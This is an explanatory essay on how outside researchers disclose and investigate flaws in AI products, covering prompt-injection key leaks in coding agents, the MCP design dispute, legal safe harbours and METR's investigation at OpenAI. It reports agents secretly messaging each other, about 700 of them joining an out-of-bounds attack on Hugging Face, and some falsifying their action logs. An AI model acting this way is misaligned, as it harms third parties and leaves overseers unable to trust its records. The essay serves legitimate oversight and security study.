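A developer may not warn its users even if it has a channel for reporting flaws. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan publicly disclosed that an outsider could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reveal secret keys. Guan had already reported all three cases privately. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes the companies' responses, and BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates and the size of Google's payment.

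| Developer | Guan's report | Bounty | Amount | Days between | Public advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | $100 | 39 | None |
| Google | 29 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | $1,337 | 83 | None |
| GitHub | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | $500 | 24 | None |

Anthropic asked whether the technique could reach more sensitive secrets, confirmed that it could, raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and then paid $100. GitHub first called the finding a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then reopened the case and deployed a fix.

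Guan complained mainly about the missing public advisories. None of the three developers published one or had the flaw entered in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. Companies often keep using old versions of a tool, and their security staff rely on both sources to learn that a version is unsafe. If Guan had not published, customers on old versions might never have heard about the flaw.

Anthropic makes a tool that reviews proposed changes to software, and it updated the security section of the tool's documentation after the report. The documentation, *Claude Code Security Review*, warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for changes from trusted people. It recommends that a human approve outside contributions before the tool runs. By that standard, a customer who lets strangers trigger the tool is going against Anthropic's advice. But the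 warning only helps customers who reread the documentation.

GitHub's first answer may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. According to The New Stack's *GitHub will start paying some bug bounty hunters in swag* (2026), poor reports written with AI were overwhelming security teams, and GitHub tightened its bounty rules in May. Staff who reject many bad reports will sometimes reject a good one. According to The Next Web, advisories are also lacking because there is no established procedure for flaws that arise from a model's behaviour and that developers can only partly fix.

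A similar report to Anthropic went much better. In January 2026 RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, told the company about a flaw in another of its coding tools on GitHub. Anthropic fixed the main problem within four days, rated the issues 7.8, paid a bounty and strengthened the tool further over the spring (The Hacker News, 2026). So a researcher can't infer from Guan's experience how Anthropic will treat the next report.

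The second dispute that April was over whether there was a flaw at all. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI models to other software and data. Many companies have built products on it. The firm OX Security argued that the standard's usual way of starting programs on a user's machine was dangerous unless the people building on it added their own checks. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design decision rather than a coding error, and says it leaves up to 200,000 servers open to takeover.

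OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how such local servers work and said the design "does represent a secure default". The makers of FastMCP, a toolkit for building on the standard, also denied that it was a vulnerability. The makers of LangChain, another toolkit, replied that application developers must check their applications' inputs. Google called it a known issue and planned no fix. According to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, the only visible step Anthropic took was to advise caution with this type of connection in its security guidance.

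The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains the reasoning behind replies like these. Someone who starts a local server is running a program on their own computer that can already do whatever they can do. The standard's code doesn't try to protect them from that program, and the maintainers state that this kind of connection "is not a sandbox". They would still accept a report if an attacker could reach the affected code remotely. Anthropic's strongest argument, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, is the practical one that filtering the commands would either break the connection or move the danger one layer down. Builders can also use the standard safely, since GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests.

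OX replied that most builders don't manage it, and that a safer default would protect everyone at once. For instance, the standard could require people to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using the riskiest settings. OX sells security products, so it benefits from alarm, and its headline number of 200,000 servers was an estimate. It had confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers, which is less than 4% of that estimate but still a lot.

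Both sides understood the code but disagreed about the threat model, meaning which attackers the standard should withstand and which are the application builder's responsibility. A fact check would not have settled this, and if OX had waited for Anthropic to agree, it might never have published. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic had donated the standard to a Linux Foundation body the previous December, so it was unclear whether Anthropic could decide the matter alone.

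Both disputes are weak evidence for skipping consultation, however, since Guan and OX both consulted first. Guan's reports led to fixes. OX wrote to many companies besides Anthropic, which led to more than 30 accepted reports and repairs to more than ten serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Private contact was fairly effective at getting products fixed but poor at getting the flaws onto the public record. The disputes support publishing without the developer's agreement, after giving it a chance to act.

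### What the law forbids and what it protects

Fear of legal trouble is a different kind of reason not to consult developers. The fear is realistic, because the voting-app company Voatz once reported a researcher to the authorities.

The most immediate restriction is usually the developer's terms of service. A researcher who breaks them may lose her account and perhaps face a lawsuit. Disclosure policies often don't make her obligations much clearer. Piao, Li and Woods found that 36% of the policies that didn't mention AI set legal requirements, and three quarters of those named no particular law, requiring only that researchers obey "all applicable laws".

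In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. Companies that suffer losses can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second offence, holding that people don't commit it merely by misusing information they are entitled to reach. The Court left open whether a written rule is enough to put part of a computer off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier. This matters for AI research because the rules researchers break are often written ones. Our researcher is fairly safe from liability when she leaks her own test messages from her own account, but not if she tries the attack on a stranger's mailbox.

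The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. An exemption, which the government reviews every three years, allows this for good-faith security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a further exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI, partly because it concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from sources other than the Act, such as companies' terms of service.

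The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that this had reassured many security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Getting a chatbot to leak a password is plainly a security test, but testing whether it gives dangerous medical advice is less clearly one. HackerOne has asked the department for guidance on AI.

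In 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to refrain from legal action. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* adds that these companies grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and promise to support them if someone else brings a claim. The commitments cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

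| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research | Lawsuits by companies, state and foreign law, and AI research that isn't clearly about security |
| Copyright exemption for security research | Bypassing technical locks on software in good faith | Breach of contract, computer-crime law, and research into bias or harmful output |
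| HackerOne's safe harbour, 2026 | Legal action by companies that adopt it, and some of their terms of service | Companies that don't adopt it, and systems that the adopter doesn't own or control |

The last limit could easily affect our researcher. The company that sells the email assistant might adopt the safe harbour while the company that made the underlying model does not. The first company would then have promised not to sue her and to support her if the second did. That support might mean only a helpful letter, and she would probably still need a lawyer.

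### Whether safe harbour removes the reason for silence

Supporters of consultation reply that safe harbour removes researchers' best excuse for not consulting. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites the lack of legal protection as one reason flaws go unreported. If a company accepts the bargain that Longpre et al. proposed and promises not to sue, researchers seem to have little reason not to write to it.

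Most developers have made no such promise. Piao, Li and Woods found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the 48 policies that mention AI and in 18% of the other 120, which is about 54 of the 264 developers, or one in five. The protection is most common among companies that have thought about AI flaws. These tend to be the large model providers, so a study of a leading chatbot is much more likely to be covered than a study of an obscure product.

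The promises also have conditions. Anthropic's policy, for example, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. A researcher comparing five assistants for a consumer magazine also has another purpose, so she may wonder whether she qualifies. If protection from lawsuits also depends on agreeing a publication date with the developer, she has to give up some of the control over timing that she wanted to keep.

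A safe harbour also would not have changed much in April 2026. The Next Web and SecurityWeek mention no legal threats against Guan or OX. The problem was that developers issued no advisories or denied that there was a flaw, which a promise not to sue would not have prevented.

Legal risk is a weak argument for publishing without notice. The risk comes mostly from the testing, and a researcher who publishes under her own name gives the developer's lawyers all the information a private email would have. She does deny them the chance to stop publication, which may matter a lot if the company is litigious, but she also gives up an easy way to show good faith. A researcher who fears a lawsuit would do better to report anonymously or through a coordinator, or to get legal advice before she starts testing.

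A safe harbour would answer more of the objections if it protected researchers who set their own publication date and told the developer in advance. The developer would have time to repair the product, and the researcher could publish without the developer agreeing that the flaw was real or giving permission.

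## The case for working from inside, and its price

A promise not to sue doesn't give a researcher access to the developer's servers. The researcher with the leaking email assistant can prove that a crafted link sends out her own mail, but she can't find out how many strangers' mailboxes have leaked the same way, whether a filter on the company's side normally stops the attack, or whether engineers knew of the weakness before launch. To learn that, she would need the company's permission to read its logs and source code and talk to its staff.

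Until recently, few outsiders got that permission. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the heads of the leading AI companies called in September 2026 for "embedded" evaluators, and the companies committed to giving outsiders access to training, testing and deployment similar to an employee's. Apollo Research tests AI models for signs that they covertly work against their developers. It welcomed the commitments but warned that they may have little effect if evaluators don't get enough access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

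### What only an insider can find out

Black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits, as Adan and colleagues note, and developers decide who gets more. A tester working from outside may miss a danger because the model refuses her requests, even though an attacker who got past the refusals could get the information he wants from the model. She may also raise a false alarm if the bare model produces dangerous-looking text through a programming interface and she doesn't know that the finished product has a filter that catches it. An evaluator who can test the model with and without its safeguards, and can see how the product is configured, should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Developers who grant this access therefore gain more accurate findings as well as the trust of customers and regulators, but someone with deep access could leak their secrets.

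Other questions concern the company's conduct rather than its product. Prompting a model can't reveal that its developer ran a safety test ten times and published the best result. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, therefore proposes four levels of audit. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the proposal, explains that second-level audits would reveal negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between a company's stated policies and its behaviour. The fourth level is meant to detect deception, and its auditors would stay for years with access to all internal information. Brundage and colleagues urge developers of the most advanced models to seek first-level audits immediately and to receive second-level ones within a year. The requirements rise steeply between levels because an auditor who relies on documents chosen by the company will mostly miss what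 the company is hiding.

Developers tend to describe a narrower job for outsiders. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. In the report, internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and outsiders may then, "where appropriate", confirm the results, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. An outsider brought in to confirm a company's claims may never look at questions the company has made no claims about. Apollo Research also builds its proposal around developers' safety claims, but its evaluators would try to falsify them as well as verify them, and would report publicly.

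Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that learns them can train a model to pass the test without making it any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on access has dealt with the developer's security and neglected the evaluator's. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in August 2026 that tried to protect both sides. AVERI, a non-profit that Brundage founded to promote audits, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw. Evaluators who use a developer's programming interface normally hand over their prompts in readable form, and developers almost never hand over the model instead. The pilot relied on agreed redactions to the code and on hardware that attests to what it is running, though both sides still had to trust Google for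 part of the process. The technique suits a fixed list of test questions, but it can't replace an interview with an engineer or help anyone choose the questions.

### Rules for keeping insiders independent

On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the evaluators wrote these rules for themselves.

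SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it follows it. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up in its public reports. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.

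The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but it has no authority to remove results to hide poor performance. The distinction may be hard to draw in practice, because the number of times a safeguard failed in a company's internal tests could be both a trade secret and an embarrassment. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. When a figure like this is removed, readers depend on that statement.

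Two of SecureBio's other practices affect whether its results are valid. It asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get and another without safety filters or safety training, and it reports publicly if its access was too limited. It also keeps some test tasks private and compares models' scores on the private tasks with their scores on the others. If a model did much better on the tasks others had seen, SecureBio would suspect the answers had leaked. It publishes its own report beside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that the company can't quote its findings out of context.

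Critics think AEF-1 is too lenient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares it with the conflict-of-interest rules of medical and scientific journals. The checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, so it misses someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

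Bak-Coleman objects that the checklist let METR correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment when one evaluator on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. However, his source for the talks is METR's own disclosures section, so METR told its readers more than the checklist required. He also cites an earlier METR report that evaluated OpenAI. A former OpenAI employee worked on that report, and its checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

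AEF-1 bars the developer under study from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but it doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar the arrangement. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman points to guidelines in heart medicine under which a panel member with a tie to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could fairly easily adopt a similar rule, letting people with such ties run tests but not write conclusions.

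Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access. An evaluator who wants the developer to invite her back has a reason to be gentle, even if she owns no shares and takes no fee. A disclosure form would help little, since every evaluator who works from inside would have to disclose the same conflict.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out stricter terms for evaluators who work on a company's premises. It says that these evaluators should keep full editorial control and that no reward should depend on their findings. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them. Companies should bring in several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other and with the company's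 staff. Evaluators should also disclose what access they had and on what terms.

Much then depends on the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says it should cover access, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection, including a safe harbour. A company may reasonably forbid evaluators to take copies off site for security, but if it also controls their notes, it can affect what they are able to write after they leave. The paper also suggests rotating evaluators so that nobody becomes too familiar with the people they assess. However, newcomers have to learn how the company works, and much of the value of being inside comes from knowing where to look.

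### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known software vulnerabilities. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research investigated from inside OpenAI. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

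An unaffiliated study could not have examined the same evidence. The messages were in a store of software packages on OpenAI's systems, and the agents' written reasoning was in transcripts that only OpenAI held. Hugging Face could see that its servers were under attack, but it could not see that many of the attackers thought their own tasks were impossible, or that they knew the attack was out of bounds and went ahead.

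METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. A yes would shift some of the blame from the model to the test, but any competent investigator would want to ask the question. The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

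OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It had publicly said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July. Neither was in scope. OpenAI's reason for the end date was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That reason suits an investigation of the attack, but not one of how the agents came to behave this way.

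Under its standard policy, METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the evidence. This was more like borrowing equipment than being paid, because METR used the credits for the investigation. But METR could not have analysed that much data in the time available without them, and OpenAI could have refused to provide them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. This right was much broader than the one SecureBio gives developers, because nearly everything METR had found, favorable or not, was non-public until the day of publication. METR had two protections. The parties agreed at the outset that it could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, and it could also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't acknowledge. In the published statement,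 METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions except where noted, which offers some reassurance to readers who trust METR.

The investigators had agreed to two days of work, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days on site in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

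### What the return visits corrected

The data improved a great deal between visits, as the table shows.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Signs of steps in the break-in | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The same set | The set probably held a minority of the activity in the attack |
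| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The earlier set, plus every transcript that matched a simple search for the message board | The agents in the set produced well over 95% of the relevant messages |

On the second visit the investigators tested whether they had been given a complete picture. They took 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The company thus confirmed that its own selection had left out most of the evidence, and it then supplied more.

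During the third visit, METR repeated the test on a new random sample. This time it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and a likely author for nearly all the others.

The fuller data changed the investigators' account of events as well as their statistics. They had taken the word "PHASEONE", which was all over the messages, to mean a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. Their earlier reading would have obscured who was coordinating whom. They also learned that some agents had tampered with the record of their own actions, so that a transcript displayed one command while the agent ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, all of it in small tests. An earlier scan for deception had missed it.

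On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data but said it was happy to publish with what it had, as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the quicker course, saying that reconstructing the full record would take substantial extra time. Nine days later, OpenAI offered a more complete set of data. A report based on the first visit would have been honest about its limits but would have given readers a poorer account of what happened.

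This is good evidence that access, especially repeated access, makes a study more accurate. But the study also depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill, because METR had no right to the second or third visit. If OpenAI had stopped after the first, METR would have had no way to fill the gaps, though it could have complained about them.

### What the access cost

METR and OpenAI exchanged drafts and comments for more than three weeks. OpenAI sent comments on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the last three rounds included redactions. It also gave feedback on the writing, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes were surely improvements, but a reader can't tell from the published text alone which sentences OpenAI's comments softened and which they made more accurate.

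METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets. But the investigation was partly about what the agents were thinking, and an outside expert needs the original words to dispute METR's reading of a passage.

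Even the notes went through OpenAI. The investigators began their draft on its premises, and the next morning OpenAI sent the draft and their supporting material to their outside accounts. There is no sign that OpenAI altered or withheld anything. A more hostile company might not send an evaluator her notes the next morning, which is the danger that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes.

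The short visits also forced METR to rely heavily on AI. To read every transcript in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so it may have shared their blind spots. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. With more time, METR would still have needed AI, but its staff could have checked more of the results by hand.

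The most important admission is in a footnote, where the investigators write that they were "consciously aware" that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and wants them to keep sharing information about incidents voluntarily. The investigators still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

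METR deserves credit for saying so, since most authors in its position would have kept quiet. The footnote is direct evidence for Bak-Coleman's point about future access, because it comes from the people who felt the pressure. It doesn't show how large the effect was, because METR doesn't list the judgement calls. Outsiders therefore can't compare what it published with what it might have written if it hadn't needed to work with OpenAI again.

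Some critics argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact the text, limit future access and withdraw the free credits. Others mainly objected to the scope and asked why the investigators had not examined the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. One of them thought that METR should have publicly withdrawn once it became clear that important activity fell outside the agreed dates. Even some of the harshest critics thought the investigators had done well with what they had, and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

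One reply to the critics was that the causes of the behaviour were out of scope. The report makes that plain, but the reply doesn't answer people who object to the scope itself. METR has a better defence in the report, where it printed the restrictions in detail, told readers that it had not verified OpenAI's separate account of the incident, and argued that involving outsiders early was valuable and set a strong precedent. If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's version of the agents' reasoning. Withdrawing might have won better terms for the next investigator, but it might also have discouraged companies from inviting one.

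It seems fair to treat the report as reliable on what happened on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and as no evidence on the matters it left out. This limit is easy to forget once a company can tell journalists that it had an independent investigation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of a similar problem on a larger scale, that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

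### Other reviews by the same evaluator

METR has worked under both tighter and looser terms. Its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew on confidential information from the company, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR's review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, also needed OpenAI's approval. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could remove material, but METR could tell readers that something important was missing. A company with a right of approval can block the whole text, including any explanation of the refusal, so readers would never learn that the report existed.

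The two GPT reviews don't show that OpenAI used this power to hide anything, but they do illustrate why a favourable report is weaker evidence under such terms. Suppose half of all reviews would be favourable and a company blocks every unfavourable one. All the published reviews will then be favourable, although every sentence in them may be true. Under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, the unfavourable reviews could at least be published with parts missing.

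Confidential evidence can make a reviewer's judgment less favorable to the developer, as it did in METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. But examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too generously. METR was able to publish its less flattering view, so access doesn't always prevent criticism, but readers have to take that view on trust because they can't see the examples behind it.

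A drawback of inside work, even when nobody interferes with it, is that other researchers cannot repeat experiments on logs that only the company holds. Readers have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, so conflicts of interest matter more than they do in outside work. Other researchers can repeat an outsider's experiment on a public chatbot, at least until the developer changes the model, and outsiders' findings have sometimes held up when insiders later checked them.

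### What drug trials and Facebook can add

There are too few AI reviews to measure how far access or money shapes findings, but medicine has far more data. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled papers comparing manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable effectiveness results about 1.27 times as often and favourable overall conclusions about 1.34 times as often. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the difference.

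That last finding is the most relevant to AI. A sponsor that can choose the dose, the rival drug or the outcome to be measured doesn't need to falsify anything. The equivalent choices in an AI evaluation are the dates in scope, the questions and the model version. If the company sets these, an evaluator can be scrupulous about everything else and still produce a report that suits the company. Neither a conflict-of-interest checklist nor a careful reading of the methods would catch this.

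The review's figures can't be applied directly to AI assessments. A drug trial usually tests whether a treatment beats an alternative, while METR was reconstructing events, and it is unclear what would count as a "favourable" result. Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs they have reason to think will work, which could explain part of the gap. The review covers funding, and METR took no fee. It gives a reason to expect some bias in AI assessments that developers pay for, but it doesn't show how much, and it is weaker evidence about assessors who receive access but no payment.

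Meta's research on the 2020 US election is a closer match on that point. Outside academics worked with Meta's staff to study how Facebook and Instagram affected users' political views. Meta didn't pay the academics, and they had the final say over what the papers said. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy in *Independence by Permission* (*Science*, 2023). But he thought the project should not be a model for later ones, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Meta's staff knew what data the company had and how its systems worked, and outsiders can't ask for something they don't know exists.

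METR ran into the same problem at OpenAI and partly solved it by testing whether its data was complete and asking for more. Wagner's account is one observer's judgement of one project at a social media company, and it can't show that Meta's control changed any result. But it does show that full control of the text, which the AI Evaluator Forum demands in its letter, leaves much of the researchers' dependence on the company in place. The academics had more editorial freedom than METR and still relied on Meta to know what there was to study.

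Reformers have mostly focused on who funds assessors and who chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This overlooks unaffiliated studies but fairly describes most work with inside access. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have the leading companies pay into a common fund, so that no assessor depended on the firm it was assessing. However, the fund would be set up by the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the same companies, so an assessor's worry might shift from offending one developer to offending all of them.

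A pooled fund also wouldn't guarantee access, since each company would still decide whom to let in and what to show them. A legal right of access would make investigators less dependent on the companies' permission, and the European Union has taken a step towards one. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act says that developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access for testing. The code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and access to test a model is much more limited than access to the logs of an incident. With an enforceable right to those logs, METR could have insisted on its second and third visits and would have had less reason to worry that a blunt report would keep the next investigator out.

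## When missing internal context makes a finding wrong

Most researchers who study AI products will continue to work from outside, without the access METR had, and even METR needed return visits to correct its picture of events. When outside researchers publish, the developer often responds that they lacked some fact known only to the company. Even if the developer is right, the finding can still stand, because a missing fact usually affects only some of a study's claims.

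The researcher with the leaking email assistant could make at least four claims: that her link makes the assistant leak mail, that it does so in 30% of attempts, that the product is unsafe, and that the developer was careless. One working demonstration is enough to show the first, but she couldn't show carelessness without knowing what the engineers knew before launch.

| What she may not know | How it could mislead her | Claims it can overturn |
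|---|---|---|
| Version | The developer replaced the model the day after her test | That the attack still works, and how often |
| Configuration | Business customers run the assistant with outside links switched off | How often it works, and that the product is unsafe for those customers |
| Server-side defences | A filter removes most malicious links before the model reads them | How often it works and, if she tested outside the product, that it works at all |
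| Threat model | The attack needs an unlocked, stolen laptop, which the developer never promised to withstand | That the product is unsafe, and that the developer was careless |
| Intended use | The developer tells customers to keep confidential mail out of a trial version | That the product is unsafe when used as advised, and that the developer was careless |
| A fix under way | Engineers found the flaw last week and will release a repair on Friday | That the developer was careless |

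An attack can still leak a customer's mail when the developer's threat model excludes it or a repair is scheduled but not yet released. Developers can also produce this kind of context after the fact, so a threat model or warning that customers could read before the study deserves more weight than one the company first mentions in its reply, particularly if the company's advertising suggested something else.

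A researcher can learn much of the relevant context without contacting the developer. She can record the version and date, read the documentation, test the product that customers buy and repeat the attack under several settings. She cannot learn this way about unreleased fixes, internal discussions or defences that did not activate during her test. If her conclusions depend on any of these, she should ask the developer about them or make a narrower claim.

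### A filter that the tester didn't know about

Suppose a company sells a customer-service chatbot built on a model that anyone can also rent through a programming interface. A tester rents the bare model and tries 100 attacks meant to extract private data. Forty succeed, and she reports that attacks on the chatbot work 40% of the time. But the chatbot also has a filter she doesn't know about, which stops nine in ten of the attacks that get past the model, so only four of her 100 attacks would have worked on the chatbot.

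The flaw is real, but her 40% rate is ten times too high. The error is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval from her 100 attempts runs from about 30% to 50%. Running a thousand more attacks on the bare model would narrow that interval without correcting the rate.

A test on the live product would have included the filter, whether or not she knew the filter existed. She would have needed more attempts to measure the lower rate well, because four successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 1% to 10%, but she would not have needed the developer's help. Her original result is also sound if she describes it as applying to the bare model, which other companies may be renting without any filter.

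The developer's 4% can also mislead. The filter stopped nine in ten of these attacks, but someone who knows how it works might write others that it seldom stops. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, 17 attempts give an even chance of at least one leak. A developer that answers a study by citing its filter should say which attacks it tested the filter against.

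The same mistake can make a finding too mild. A bare model can only produce text, but an email assistant can send that text as a message. A tester who found no dangerous behaviour in the bare model might wrongly reassure the assistant's users. Developers have little reason to complain about errors in their favour, so these errors are more likely to go uncorrected.

### How an inside audit checked MIT's study of Voatz

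The most thorough check of whether missing context made an outsider's findings wrong involved a voting app, not an AI product. Voatz, a Boston company, made an app for voting by phone, which West Virginia let some voters use in the 2018 midterm elections. In February 2020, three MIT researchers published a critical study of the app. Voatz replied that the researchers didn't know how its system worked, and an auditor with the source code then checked their claims one by one.

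For *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner took the newest version of Voatz's Android app available in Google's app store on 1 January 2020 and decompiled it into readable code. They then wrote a server, about 1,200 lines long, that answered the app as Voatz's server appeared to. To connect the app to this server, they had to switch off some of the app's protections, including its malware detection. They never connected to Voatz's real servers because they thought doing so would be legally and ethically unacceptable.

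The MIT researchers had reason to avoid testing the live app. In 2018 a researcher at the University of Michigan had studied it while it was running. Voatz treated the researcher as an attacker and reported the matter to the authorities, and the FBI investigated. The company had also declined to publish a formal description of its system, citing its intellectual property. Testing the live product would have solved the problem in the chatbot example, but here it might have led to another FBI investigation. Voatz was therefore partly responsible for the gaps it later complained about.

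Where the MIT researchers couldn't see how something worked, they made assumptions in Voatz's favour. For instance, they assumed that the company recorded every exchange between phone and server on a secure blockchain, a shared record that nobody could alter afterwards. They thought this unlikely, but an attack that succeeds under the most favourable assumption would also succeed against the real system. They also listed what they could not confirm and made no claims about the iPhone app.

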